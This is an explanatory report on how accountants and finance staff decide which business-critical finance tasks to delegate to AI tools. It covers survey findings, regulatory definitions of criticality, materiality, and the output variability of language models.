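# Human oversight of AI in business-critical finance decisions: what accountants and finance staff will and will not delegate

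## The finance work, the AI tools and the people who were asked

Human oversight of AI in finance means that people direct, check and approve the work AI software does in an organisation's bookkeeping, payments, forecasting, reporting or audit. Accountants have automated parts of this work for decades with software that follows prewritten rules. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, can automate work that nobody could reduce to rules, such as summarising a contract or explaining why a department overspent. They also make mistakes, often in fluent and confident prose. Since 2024, professional bodies, regulators and software companies have been asking accountants which work they would give to these systems and what a person must still check.

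### From invoice to audit report

Suppose a large furniture maker buys timber for £12,000. The timber arrives on 28 March and the invoice on 3 April. A clerk in accounts payable, the team that handles bills, compares the invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record, a check accountants call the three-way match. If prices and quantities agree, the clerk codes the invoice, which means choosing the account it belongs in, and the manager who ordered the timber approves it. Someone else releases the money. Companies usually have different people enter and pay a bill, and many want two people to authorise larger bank transfers, so that a false invoice has to get past more than one person.

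The purchase also goes into the general ledger, the master record of the company's transactions. Because the timber came in March and the bill in April, an accountant has to record the £12,000 as a debt in March's books. The accountant does this at month-end close, the few days when the team completes the month's entries and reconciles the ledger with the bank statements. The financial controller, who runs the accounting team, signs off the result.

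From here on, the £12,000 appears only as part of larger totals. Analysts use the March figures to forecast cash and profit for the rest of the year. The chief financial officer (CFO) is responsible for the forecast and includes it in a paper to the board, perhaps to support a loan for a second factory. An error in a forecast is harder to catch than an error in an invoice because there is no document yet to compare it with.

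Once a year the company publishes accounts. In the UK, the board approves them and a director signs the balance sheet on its behalf. At a company listed in the United States, the chief executive and the CFO each certify the annual report. Before publication, auditors from an independent firm test whether the accounts are free of material errors, which are errors that could change a reader's decision. They may include the timber invoice in a sample and trace it back to the delivery record. In the UK, the engagement partner, who is the auditor in charge, signs the audit report. The *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, says that the firm and that partner keep full responsibility for audit quality whatever AI tools the team used.

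Each of these signatures is a sign-off, by which a named person takes responsibility for a figure, document or decision. That person need not have done the work. A CFO who signs the accounts has almost certainly never seen the timber invoice, so finance already depends on delegating work and trusting the results.

Delegation means letting an AI system produce a result or take an action that would otherwise fall to a person. Reliance means acting on the system's output, whether or not anyone has checked it, and validation means checking the output against evidence first. If software codes the timber as "repairs", the company has delegated the coding. A clerk who posts the entry unread is relying on it, while one who first compares it with the invoice is validating it and will probably catch the mistake. Professional judgement means applying training, experience and ethical standards to a question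 that the rules do not settle, such as how much the timber is worth after half of it has warped.

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) defines a "human in the loop" as a person who directs, authorises or reviews an AI system's actions or outputs while it runs. This includes both someone who types a request into a chatbot and someone who approves every payment one by one, so the term alone is a poor guide to how much checking goes on.

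### Three kinds of tool

Fixed-rule automation follows written instructions. For example, the software might approve an invoice for payment if the amount is within 1% of the order, and otherwise send it to a clerk. The same invoice always gets the same result, and if the result is wrong, someone can find the rule and change it. But the software can mishandle cases the rule's writer did not foresee, such as a supplier billing one delivery in two parts. Many finance products add machine learning, which finds patterns in past data and uses them to predict when a customer will pay, for example, or to flag an odd invoice. A trained model normally returns the same score for the same input until someone retrains it.

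Generative AI assistants produce text, formulas or code in reply to a request. *Enabling finance insight*, a July 2026 report by the international accountancy bodies ACCA and CA ANZ, describes uses such as turning profit-and-loss tables into a summary for the board and answering employees' questions about the travel policy. Many accountants have an assistant whether or not they looked for one, because vendors build them into software accountants already use. Microsoft has Copilot, and Intuit has put Intuit Assist into QuickBooks.

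AI agents carry out several steps towards a goal, using other software as they go. An agent that receives the timber invoice could look up the order, check the delivery record, email the supplier about a discrepancy, post the entry and queue the payment. How much of this happens without a person varies widely. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes five tiers of autonomy. In the first and lowest, the software only suggests a code for the invoice and a person does the rest. In the second, a person calls on it for each action. In the third, it works through the whole sequence but stops for approval before every action that matters. In the fourth, it completes ordinary invoices alone and refers an invoice to a person when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. In the fifth, nobody approves anything at the time; fixed limits block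 whatever falls outside the agent's remit, and a person gets a notice afterwards.

Other sources define agentic AI differently. The FRC requires only "some degree of autonomy", whereas the Journal of Accountancy's *Agentic AI is handling more finance work* defines it as able to do complex tasks with little or no human oversight. Two finance chiefs who both report using "agents" may therefore mean quite different software.

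Unlike fixed rules, assistants and agents can give different answers to the same input. A language model writes its answer in small pieces of text. For each piece, it calculates how probable every possible continuation is, then usually picks one at random, favouring the more probable ones. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At zero, the model should always pick the most probable piece and so give the same answer each time.

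An AI tool often gives different answers to the same prompt. Computers round the numbers they add, so a long sum can come out slightly different when the order of addition changes. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change that order. When two possible next words are nearly tied, the rounding determines which one the tool picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that word.

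Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, measured how far this goes in commercial products. The documents concerned medical devices, but the task is close to one an auditor might set: decide whether a file meets a stated requirement, and quote the evidence. Suzuki took seven models, reached each through two commercial routes, and sent 70 requests five times a day on two days. All fourteen combinations gave varying output, and twelve changed their verdict on at least one request. In one case Claude Opus 5.5 found a requirement satisfied in one run and not satisfied in the next, citing different studies from the same document, and in the other three runs it answered that it could not determine the matter. (Temperature zero was no way out for most of them, since eight of the fourteen rejected the setting.)

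The quoted evidence changed more often than the verdict. When Opus 5.5 was used through its maker's own service, the verdict varied within a day on 11 of the 70 requests, and the cited passages varied on 23. One Google model gave steady verdicts all day, but gave a different verdict the next day on one or two requests. A company that tested that model on a single day would have missed the change.

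Suzuki also ran an openly available model on a private server, with and without a technique that prevents the way requests are grouped from affecting the arithmetic. With the technique, all 350 outputs matched the reference outputs exactly. Without it, the full output varied on 58 of the 70 requests, but the verdict varied on only 5, so most of the variation was in the wording or the evidence.

Numerical answers may vary little when a request is repeated. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) reports 6,075 forecasting requests, each sent to a language model three times. About 96% of the variance in the answers came from differences between the survey responses behind the requests, and very little came from repetition. Consistency also depends on the task and the model. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) tested models that are now old on financial tasks. Two small models gave identical answers every time at temperature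 zero, while a much larger one was consistent only 12.5% of the time across tasks and settings. Database queries varied less than answers based on retrieved documents.

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, had models run one data analysis ten times in each of 48 set-ups. Even at temperature zero, some runs supported different conclusions about the same research question. Cui and Alexander point out that human analysts differ too. But a controller can ask two accountants why they disagree and expect each to stand by an answer, which is much less certain with a model.

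Inconsistent answers can have more serious effects when they come from an agent. An assistant produces drafts for someone to read, but an agent may already have acted on its answer, for example by emailing a supplier. The FRC also warns that a small error in one component can grow as other components process it. It suggests surrounding the language model with fixed rules, such as requiring figures to fall in a plausible range or a person to authorise certain actions. Products built this way combine older, rule-based automation with language models.

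### Who has been asked, and how

The technology company Maximor surveyed 100 CFOs at companies with annual revenue between $50 million and $500 million. The Journal of Accountancy reported the answers, and CFO Dive identifies Maximor as the sponsor. The accounting software company AccountsIQ commissioned a survey of finance leaders in the UK and Ireland, described in Financial IT's *Finance Leaders Cautious About AI Despite Recognising Productivity Benefits, New Research Reveals* (2026). Medius' *AI and Trust* (2026), also from a software vendor, covers finance professionals more broadly.

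The professional bodies surveyed accountants at all levels. ACCA and CA ANZ surveyed 1,600 finance professionals, of whom 23% work in the UK, 23% in Oceania and only 2% in North America. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,718 members for Chartered Accountants Worldwide, a group of chartered institutes, between September and December 2024 (Chartered Accountants ANZ, 2025). That makes the data old for this subject. ICAS (2026), the Scottish institute, instead studied one mid-sized UK accounting firm in depth for a year. Its researchers surveyed more than 200 people there, interviewed 50 and wrote four case studies.

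The research company IDC surveyed 1,005 people in audit and accounting for Caseware, which sells audit software. Caseware's *New Research Shows Two-Thirds of Audit and Accounting Professionals Actively Embrace AI* (2026) reports that all of them were at director level or above, and its *AI is now core to US audit firms* (2026) dates the survey to December 2025. The sample therefore excludes junior auditors, who do much of the checking. Tax advisers are the least visible group because none of these surveys set out to sample them separately, so any who took part did so as members of an institute or staff of a practice.

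A survey can show what share of respondents chose each option and whether, say, partners answer differently from CFOs, but not whether people do what they say. It also seldom shows how respondents understood a word like "critical". How far the percentages apply to anyone else depends on who answered and who funded the survey. Chartered Accountants Worldwide used an open link without quotas and cautions that its percentages describe the respondents, not all chartered accountants.

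A roundtable is a guided discussion among a small group. Participants can explain their reasons, disagree, and raise risks that a questionnaire didn't list, but the discussion doesn't produce percentages. The organisers also choose who takes part. The IAASB, which writes international auditing standards, describes one series in *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026). It brought together auditors, regulators, investors, academics and members of audit committees, the board committees that oversee a company's audit. Accountancy Europe announced the European session as "by invitation only". ICAEW (2024), the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, held earlier roundtables on the ethics of AI with people from practice, industry, policy and universities.

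| Body | Date | Who took part | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAEW | April–May 2024 | Over 40 people at roundtables | ICAEW |
| Chartered Accountants Worldwide | September–December 2024 | 2,718 members of 13 institutes | Chartered Accountants Worldwide |
| IAASB | Second half of 2025 | Over 240 people at eight roundtables | IAASB |
| IDC, for Caseware | December 2025 | 1,005 senior audit and accounting staff in six countries or regions | Caseware (vendor) |
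| Maximor, via CFO Dive | Reported January 2026 | 100 CFOs of mid-sized companies | Maximor (vendor) |
| ICAS | Published March 2026 | Over 200 survey respondents and 50 interviews at one UK firm | ICAS |
| ACCA and CA ANZ | Published July 2026 | 1,600 finance professionals, plus roundtables and interviews | ACCA and CA ANZ |

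## What accountants and finance staff count as business-critical

Work is business-critical if an error in it could do serious financial, legal or reputational harm to an organisation or to the people who rely on its figures. Most accountants would accept that description but could still disagree about a particular task, because it doesn't specify how serious the harm must be or who must suffer it, and the surveys seldom specify either.

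### How the surveys use the word

Deloitte's *Finance Trends* surveyed 1,434 finance leaders in spring 2026, all at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Of these, 77% were comfortable with AI agents making some decisions on their own, but only 14% were comfortable with fully autonomous agents for "more critical decisions". Deloitte's article does not define that phrase, so one CFO may have pictured a £5 million payment and another the choice of a depreciation method. The 14% figure also involves more autonomy as well as more important decisions, so the drop from 77% doesn't measure the effect of importance alone. Deloitte's interviews with 12 finance executives were more specific, with regulatory reporting and tax identified as higher-risk activities.

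Financial IT reports that many organisations in the AccountsIQ survey were reluctant to rely on AI for "critical financial decisions" without human validation. The article contrasts these decisions with the main current uses of AI, which include automated reporting. Reporting therefore counts as routine here but as risky in Deloitte's interviews. Both may be right, because "reporting" can mean a weekly sales summary or a filing with a regulator.

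Other surveys use similar terms. Fortune (2025) describes a Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey of 603 business and technology leaders, sponsored by the automation company Workato and Amazon Web Services. Only 6% fully trusted AI agents to run "core business processes" by themselves, and 43% trusted them only with limited or routine operational tasks. But a core process can consist mostly of routine steps. Billing customers is core to almost any company, for example, and most individual bills are routine.

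The Journal of Accountancy's *Agentic AI is handling more finance work, but can CFOs trust it?* reports that two-thirds of the CFOs in Maximor's survey said human oversight of agents was extremely or very critical to accuracy. This shows how much CFOs value oversight across the finance function, but not which tasks they consider critical.

Companies often don't write down which AI decisions need human approval either. In the Medius survey, 90% of finance professionals said they keep a threshold above which a person must approve an AI decision, but 46% described the thresholds as "understood but not formally documented".

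### The tests people apply

The amount at stake is the most obvious test of whether a decision is business-critical. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), included exposure and book or market value among the measures firms could use to rate an AI system's impact.

An interviewee in AAT Comment's *How accounting professionals can stay confident, accountable and compliant* argues that the line for human review should be set by "architecture, not by transaction value or volume". The interviewee's team had run a fixed-rule accounting system for very small UK businesses. When the system referred only exceptions to a person, the work took 12 minutes per client per month, compared with 71 minutes by hand. When qualified accountants drove every stage using the same rules, it took 49 minutes. On this view,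 a company should decide in advance which cases the software must refer and keep people out of the rest, however large the sums. However, the interviewee is describing their own team's system, and a fixed-rule system is a poor guide to how a language model would behave.

Few sources state reversibility as a rule, but some recommendations clearly reflect it. ACCA and CA ANZ recommend read-only tasks for early experiments with agents. A tool that can only read the ledger may give a wrong answer, but it can't make a payment. FSN's *Agentic AI in Finance* (2026) places agents in a middle ground where they analyse figures and, "where appropriate", take controlled action that a person has approved. In one example, an agent changes a budget model when a manager revises hiring plans. An analyst can reverse a mistaken change as long as no one has been hired yet.

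Many finance leaders also care about who will read the result. *Fact-Checking AI is Taking Up More of CFOs' and Finance Teams' Time* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that a vast majority of CFOs surveyed by the software vendor Datarails did not trust AI to produce board-ready materials. Directors, like outside readers, rely on figures they did not prepare. The CFOs' worry has some basis, as *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that 26% of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that reached the board or an external audience.

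In a 2025 Deloitte poll reported in Insurance-Canada.ca's *Trust Emerges as Main Barrier to Agentic AI Adoption* (2025), 59.7% trusted AI agents to decide only within a defined framework and wanted people to keep making the judgement calls. Another 2.7% trusted agents with judgement calls as well, and 19.9% did not trust them with any decision. However, a decision can require judgement without being important. Whether a £40 lunch with a former client counts as a business expense may take some thought, but the answer matters very little. The Bank of England survey included both criteria when it described semi-autonomous AI as designed to involve people in "critical or ambiguous decisions".

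ICAEW's *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) describes roundtables where participants raised AI's effects on individuals. One said that financial firms were considering the "customer impacts" of generative AI, so its only live uses were in the back office, such as drafting code. Participants also cited Air Canada, which was liable for wrong information its chatbot gave passengers. Adoption has increased considerably since then, but harm to a customer or employee remains a separate concern from loss to the company. The EU AI Act's high-risk category is also based partly on such harm.

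Participants also raised the issue of scale, and one said that once a company scales up an AI tool, "you scale the risk as well". Software that applies a rule incorrectly can quickly get every invoice wrong, whereas a clerk who misunderstands the rule would affect only some of them.

Finally, some people judge whether a task is business-critical by who will be blamed if it goes wrong. "CFOs ultimately retain accountability for our Financial Reporting," an interviewee says in ICAEW's *AI and ethics*. This test is too broad to separate tasks, because the CFO answers for the accounts and the accounts include every invoice. It also assumes that someone has accepted responsibility. FM magazine's *Are finance leaders moving too fast on agentic AI?* reports a survey by the tax software company Avalara of more than 1,500 senior finance leaders who had recently used AI agents. In that survey, 23%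 said that accountability for a significant AI error would be unclear or would sit with no single person or team.

### Why materiality is a different measure

Accountants already have a formal measure of importance, called materiality. An error is material if it could change a decision made by a reader of the accounts. Auditors set a figure for this, often starting at about 5% of profit before tax for a profitable company. If the furniture maker earns £4 million before tax, its auditors might set materiality at £200,000 and concentrate on errors that could, alone or together, exceed that sum.

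Suppose an AI tool misreads a maintenance contract and records each month's £20,000 repair bill as a purchase of equipment. The company should deduct the full bill from that month's profit, but the error spreads the cost over the equipment's supposed life of ten years. After a year the tool has misclassified £240,000, of which the company has deducted only £13,000. Profit is therefore £227,000 too high, and the accounts are materially wrong. A manager who compared each month's entry with the £200,000 materiality limit would have approved all twelve, because each was only a tenth of the limit.

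In a second case, a fraudster poses as the timber supplier and emails the company new bank details. The company pays the next £12,000 invoice to the fraudster. The loss is 6% of materiality and on its own would probably not change any investor's view of the company. But accounts payable staff would still consider the change of bank details important, because the bank may be unable to recover the money, the real supplier still wants to be paid, and the next payment will go to the same account unless someone notices.

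Auditors consider the nature of an error as well as its size. A £12,000 fraud by the CFO could be material because it casts doubt on everything else the CFO has told them. The same fraud by a stranger would cost the company just as much but give auditors less reason to doubt the accounts.

A figure can also be highly material and easy to check. If an AI tool reports a bank balance of £3 million and the true balance is £300,000, the error is far above the auditors' materiality threshold, but anyone who opens the bank statement will see it. Materiality measures how much an error would matter to readers of the accounts, not how likely the error is to reach them or whether the company could recover from it.

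The difference affects how to read claims about accuracy. The AAT Comment interviewee reports a "zero defect rate against materiality" for the automated system. This means the system made no errors large enough to count as material, but it could have made any number of smaller ones.

### How financial regulators draw the line

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which sets rules for technology risk at financial firms such as banks and insurers, defines a "critical or important function". In the text that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, a function qualifies if its disruption would materially impair a financial firm's performance or the soundness or continuity of its services. It also qualifies if its failure or defective performance would materially impair the financial firm's compliance with its authorisation or with financial services law.

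This definition suits breakdowns better than errors that go unnoticed. A payment system that stops for two days is plainly a disruption, but an AI tool that underestimates an insurer's claims every month disrupts nothing, at least until somebody discovers the error. Such a tool fits most naturally under the part of DORA's definition that covers defective performance and compliance.

DORA does not list critical functions. According to an official answer published by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, the law leaves "function" undefined so that firms can identify functions in line with their own organisation. Each firm must designate which of its functions are critical or important. These can include support functions as well as core business, so a bank could designate its accounts department.

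In their 2024 survey, the Bank of England and the FCA used "materiality" to describe AI systems instead of errors in accounts, defining it as a rating of a use case's impact. Firms could consider size, including the number of customers a model applies to, as well as the model's purpose, its importance to business decisions and its possible effect on solvency and financial performance. Because such a rating covers everything a system does, it would make the repeated £20,000 error easier to catch than a limit on each entry would.

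The 118 firms that responded rated 62% of their AI uses as low materiality, 22% as medium and 16% as high. High ratings were most common in general insurance, risk and compliance, and retail banking. For foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, they rated 12% of uses high and 71% low. Each firm rated its own systems, so two banks could have given the same fraud detector different ratings.

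The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October, is the fourth and latest edition of the survey. It put adoption at 86%, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*; the 2024 figure was 75%. Outside suppliers now provide the AI in 53% of high-materiality systems, according to Wraight (2026) in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of their third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances about safety. So a firm may call a system highly important and know little about how it works. The same article reports that 80% of respondents had deployed agents and 2% gave them high autonomy.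 About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, so each percentage point represents roughly one firm.

Jersey's financial regulator, the JFSC, published a "materiality ladder" for AI uses in an appendix to its *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey's financial services sector* (2026). The guidance asks only for light controls on low-impact productivity tools. It creates no new requirements, and neither it nor DORA applies to a furniture maker.

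### Sorting work by what suits an agent

In their July 2026 report, ACCA and CA ANZ call for human oversight "particularly for critical financial processes". They don't define these processes, but they do sort work by how well it suits an AI agent. They recommend starting with read-only, informational and administrative tasks, where the agent advises and a person reviews. For highly standardised processes that vary little, such as regulatory disclosures, they say rule-based systems are often preferable. Agents may add more value where the work varies, for example in gathering information from many places or analysing compliance. The report credits this reasoning to the consultancy McKinsey.

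The sorting makes sense because language models can give different answers to the same request. If a disclosure requires the same calculation every quarter, an agent would add uncertainty for no benefit. Such a disclosure may be highly critical and still need very little human labour. An agent could be more useful for compliance analysis, such as comparing 300 supplier contracts with company policy, because every contract is worded differently, but a missed clause might be expensive.

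Opinions can differ widely on which uses of AI are lower-risk. The report's example is Alfred, an agent that Hewlett Packard Enterprise built to analyse data for its operational performance reviews. The company's CFO, Marie Myers, regards credit and collections, payables and receivables, and forecasting as good next steps. But a CFO who distrusts AI for board papers might also hesitate to use Alfred, since senior executives act on its analysis.

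ACCA and CA ANZ also say that AI cannot replace human judgement in financial reporting or "high-risk execution", because its results are not reproducible. But elsewhere they list automatically blocking transactions and adjusting customers' credit limits as uses of AI, and the customers affected may well consider those actions high-risk. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the restriction is mainly about language models, since conventional scoring models are more consistent. The restriction still allows AI to assist people. In one of the report's case studies, experts at the consulting firm KSIB prepare year-end estimates with AI tools and review the work at every stage.

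### Five tasks under the tests

The tests give conflicting results for ordinary work at the furniture maker. One of the five tasks below is an impairment estimate, which determines how much the company must write down an asset worth less than the books show.

| Task | Amount at stake | Can the company undo an error? | Who relies on the result? | Judgement | Effect on individuals | Who answers for it? |
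|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice coding | Small per invoice, large if the error repeats | Yes, with a correcting entry | Outsiders, but only through totals | Little | Very little | Financial controller |
| Supplier bank-detail change | Every payment until someone notices | The record, yes; the money, often not | The supplier | Little | Serious if the supplier is a sole trader | Whoever approves the change |
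| Cash forecast | Large if it supports a loan | Yes, until someone acts on it | The board, perhaps a lender | Much | Indirect, such as job cuts | CFO |
| Impairment estimate | Often large | Yes, until publication | Investors and lenders | Much | Very little | Board |
| Tax filing | Tax due, plus any penalties | Often, though penalties may remain | Tax authority | Some | Very little for company tax | The company |

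The criteria conflict most over changes to the supplier's bank details. People who reserve only judgement calls for humans would delegate this task to software, because the procedure is simple: telephone the supplier on a number already on file and confirm the change. A materiality test wouldn't flag the task either, since each payment is only £12,000. But people who consider whether the company can get its money back would insist that a person handle it.

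The impairment estimate, by contrast, is business-critical on most of the tests. Suppose an old factory is recorded in the books at £6 million and should bring in £500,000 a year indefinitely. To find what that income is worth today, an accountant divides it by a discount rate, which reflects risk and the delay in receiving the money. At 8% the factory is worth £6.25 million and needs no write-down. At 10% it is worth £5 million, and the company must report a £1 million loss. Choosing between 8% and 10% takes judgement, investors will rely on the result, and the difference is five times materiality. However, an AI tool's first draft does no damage by itself, because the finance team has weeks to change it before the accounts are published.

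A cash forecast is riskier than it looks. If the board borrows for a second factory because of a wrong forecast, revising the forecast the next month won't cancel the loan. The forecast looks safe because it stays inside the company, the team revises it every month, and nobody signs it as a director signs the balance sheet. This may be why Avalara found agents working autonomously slightly more often in planning and analysis, at 19%, than in the other six processes it asked about.

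Coding a single invoice is routine by every test, but invoice coding becomes business-critical when the same software codes every invoice, as with the maintenance contract. A company could therefore sensibly leave individual entries unchecked and have someone review the pattern each month.

Tax filing is hard to classify because it involves several kinds of work. Copying figures from the ledger into the return is standardised, and ACCA and CA ANZ's reasoning would favour fixed rules for it. Deciding whether the cost of a new workshop qualifies for tax relief may require judgement. Submitting the return commits the company to its contents, which helps explain why Deloitte's interviewees put tax among the higher-risk activities. The controller could let software fill in the return, but settle the relief claim with a tax adviser and allow only the tax manager to submit the return.

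## Which tasks they hand to AI and which they keep

Accountants are most willing to delegate tasks whose results they can check against a document, such as copying the rent from a lease. Very few would let AI finish a board report without review. Forecasting is among the most common uses of AI in finance, yet fewer than half of the finance leaders in one survey would let AI do it without approval.

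Broad survey questions don't show these differences. *Accountants Growing More Comfortable With AI's Expanding Role* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025) describes a survey by the trade publication Accounting Today and its publisher, Arizent. Of the respondents, 72% felt comfortable using technology for jobs that traditionally required human effort, and 64% said their firms already did so for at least one such job. But "technology" could mean a receipt scanner or a chatbot, and the 64% could include firms that have handed over one task as well as firms that have handed over fifty. The firms most often used AI for research and fact-checking, client communications and automating workflows.

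### Extracting and comparing data

DataSnipper, which sells AI software to audit and finance teams, surveyed more than 200 people in those fields for its *AI Report 2026* (2026). Most were comfortable letting AI work autonomously on extracting data (80%), comparing documents (79%), identifying risks (69%) and drafting documentation (66%), but only 38% were comfortable with it handling final audit sign-off.

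Suppose an auditor needs the rent, start date and length of 60 leases in a spreadsheet. An AI tool can fill in the 180 cells, and the auditor can check any of them by opening the lease. A list of risks is harder to check. If the tool flags five unusual payments, the auditor can look into those five, but the list won't show whether the tool missed a sixth.

Respondents also found AI most valuable for work with documents: 79% for extracting data, 74% for summarising and 71% for review and comparison. DataSnipper says this is because these tasks have a clear right answer. That is true of finding the rent in a lease, but two careful accountants could summarise the same lease quite differently. The explanation also fits badly with the lowest score, 45% for reconciling financial data. A bank reconciliation has a clear right answer, since the ledger either agrees with the bank or doesn't. Perhaps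 rule-based software already does most of the matching, which would leave AI less to add.

Most of this use is still occasional. In the same survey, 46% used AI only for specific tasks and 10% had fully embedded it in their work.

### Emails, summaries and judgement at one firm

Researchers from Alliance Manchester and Aston business schools carried out the year-long ICAS study at Beever and Struthers, now part of Menzies. Of the more than 200 staff who answered the survey, 53% used generative AI to write emails and edit text, 46% to summarise meetings or documents, and about 33% for spreadsheets or other software tasks.

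ICAS reports that 74% of staff said AI sped up their tasks, but only 22% said it had substantially increased their overall work rate. This may be because emails and summaries take up a small part of the day, or because staff spend the saved time checking. 72% feared errors or incorrect decisions and 52% were concerned about the privacy of client data, but only 21% thought AI might affect their job security. These percentages come from one firm that took part in the research, and its staff received some training during it. They also measure use, not delegation without review, since someone who drafts an email with AI will usually read it before sending it.

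*ChatGPT Trials in Audit at Beever and Struthers*, by Joshi, Huang and colleagues, describes an earlier trial at the firm. In July and August 2024, volunteers under 30 used ChatGPT in their daily work and kept diaries. One had it write a description of a payroll test and reckoned this saved 30 minutes. Another used it to summarise FRS 102, a UK accounting standard that runs to hundreds of pages, and others pasted in broken spreadsheet formulas. When one volunteer asked which set of board minutes a figure came from, ChatGPT first gave the wrong file. None of these tasks required it to decide whether a client's accounts were right. The models have improved greatly since 2024, but the tasks closely resemble those in the later survey.

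For the main study, the researchers followed four people for six months. *AI in accountancy* (Herman, 2026) lists the resulting case studies: research for corporate finance, benchmarking for internal audit, extracting information from Companies House (the UK's public register of companies), and reviewing board minutes to plan an audit.

The Companies House case is similar to the lease example, because there is a public record to check against. Board minutes are trickier. Auditors read them for anything that might affect the accounts. Suppose the furniture maker's minutes run to 90 pages, and one sentence records that the directors discussed closing the old factory and postponed the decision. A summary of the board's decisions could leave this out, since no decision was made about the factory. An auditor who saw the sentence would ask whether the factory was still worth the £6 million in the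 books.

*Generative AI in Accounting and Auditing*, which summarises 22 interviews at the firm, warns that when accountants there used ChatGPT to condense board minutes, policies and client data, the summaries could lose context that an auditor needs. So summarising, one of the tasks people delegate most, includes judging what matters. Herman reports that ICAS advises checking summaries against the original sources and noticing whether the AI is filtering what the reader sees.

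ICAS concludes that generative AI does best on routine, structured tasks, while work that needs nuanced understanding, collaboration or ethical decisions still relies on people. *Generative AI and Professional Judgement*, by Chai, Nicholson and colleagues, reports a similar split in its preliminary findings from the firm. Staff used AI as a "sparring partner" on well-defined tasks that seemed less risky, and mostly left complex and risky ones to human experts.

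In practice the division was less clear. Professionals used AI to explore other lines of reasoning and to "support all stages of the judgement process", according to Leonid Sokolovskyy, one of the researchers, in Alliance Manchester Business School's *AI cannot replace human judgement in accounting, ICAS study shows*. Chai, Nicholson and colleagues (2025) go further in *Understanding the Impact of Generative AI on Professional Judgement*, describing AI as encroaching on human judgement.

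These findings are compatible if keeping a judgement means making the final decision. An accountant might ask a chatbot for the arguments for and against treating a repair bill as equipment, then decide from its list. If the list lacks the best argument, the accountant may never think of it.

### Invoices and routine bookkeeping

Accounts payable is another early candidate for AI because the work is repetitive and almost every entry has a document behind it. *Finance Leaders Are Ready to Increase AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a Forrester Consulting study for Basware, which sells invoice software. In the study, 67% of finance and accounts-payable decision-makers already used AI for particular accounts-payable tasks. Only 39% ran "AI centers of excellence" (central teams that organise and support a company's use of AI) at scale. When choosing AI, 64% put stability and compliance ahead of innovation.

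The 67% would include a company that uses AI only to read the supplier's name off a PDF and leaves everything else to a clerk, so it doesn't mean that AI pays the bills at two-thirds of companies. The figure also doesn't separate coding an invoice from changing a supplier's bank details, which carry very different risks. Basware proposes three levels of authority, from "Advisor" through "Collaborator" to "Operator", with AI moving up only as it proves reliable.

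The AccountsIQ survey of UK and Irish finance leaders asked more directly about unsupervised action, and 64% said they would be comfortable letting AI execute actions without human approval. However, 66% also worried that AI could reduce human oversight or control in their finance function over the next 12 months. If everyone answered both questions, at least 30% of respondents held both views. They may have been thinking of different actions for each question, or they may be comfortable with each action but uneasy about how much AI does overall.

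In TechRadar's *AI is reshaping the finance industry*, AccountsIQ's chief technology officer says that most finance leaders let AI handle routine administration such as reconciliations, while people keep the important financial decisions. Examples of the routine work include matching customers' payments to their invoices and generating entries for bills paid in advance.

Another example is software that spots possible fixed assets, such as machinery, as invoices arrive and fills in the form to record them. It could wrongly record the furniture maker's £20,000 repair bills as equipment. Because the software only prefills the form, somebody has a chance to catch the mistake if they also read the invoice.

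### Drafting the annual report

Finance teams also let AI do some of the writing in corporate reports. The FRC's *The use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Corporate Reporting* describes research by Lancaster University, which combined 103 survey responses with 39 interviews in 2026. The research found that 39% of organisations already used generative AI for reporting and a further 31% were piloting it. Among respondents, 61% used it to draft narrative sections, 57% to copyedit and 44% to check that different parts of a report agreed.

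The interviewees were more cautious than the 61% suggests. When they used AI for drafting, they mostly had it update last year's text or describe a chart. They were reluctant to use it for management's explanation of performance or its view of the future. Some feared errors, and they also wanted investors to hear management's own voice. Anyone can check whether "revenue rose 4% to £52 million" is correct, but a statement such as "we expect demand to recover by autumn" tells investors what the directors believe. The directors must therefore hold that view, even if an AI tool phrases it.

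Some companies also used AI to review documents. One interviewee was piloting a tool that compared the annual report with issues the regulator had highlighted, and another used Copilot to check draft disclosures against auditors' checklists. These uses carry less risk than drafting because a false alarm wastes only a few minutes, although a missed problem could still leave the team falsely reassured. Among those using generative AI, 36% used it to interpret reporting standards and track changes in regulation.

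### Why forecasting scores lower

The share of AccountsIQ's respondents who were comfortable with AI acting without approval fell from 64% to 41% when the task was forecasting. According to Enterprise Times' *Finance leaders approach AI with optimistic caution* (2026), AccountsIQ did not publish a report on the survey or supply the full data set. The announcement omits the sample size and the exact questions. Chance alone could explain a 23-point drop only if the sample were very small, so the difference is probably real, at least among these respondents.

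The wording may explain part of this. It's unclear what it would mean for AI to "execute" a forecast without approval, since a forecast is a prediction rather than an action like posting an entry. Some respondents may have pictured AI updating a spreadsheet, and others may have pictured it sending the numbers to the board.

Finance staff also have good reasons to treat forecasts differently. People may act on a forecast before anyone can check it against the result, as with the loan for the second factory. The ledger also lacks some of the facts a forecast needs. If a hotel chain that buys a fifth of the company's furniture has just told the sales director it is leaving, AI working from past sales will forecast another good year.

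KPMG's *AI in Finance 2026* found that 76% of organisations were actively using AI in financial planning. The survey covered 1,013 senior leaders in 20 countries, all at organisations with annual revenue of at least $250 million. Because 58% of respondents worked in technology or financial services, the share is probably lower in finance departments generally.

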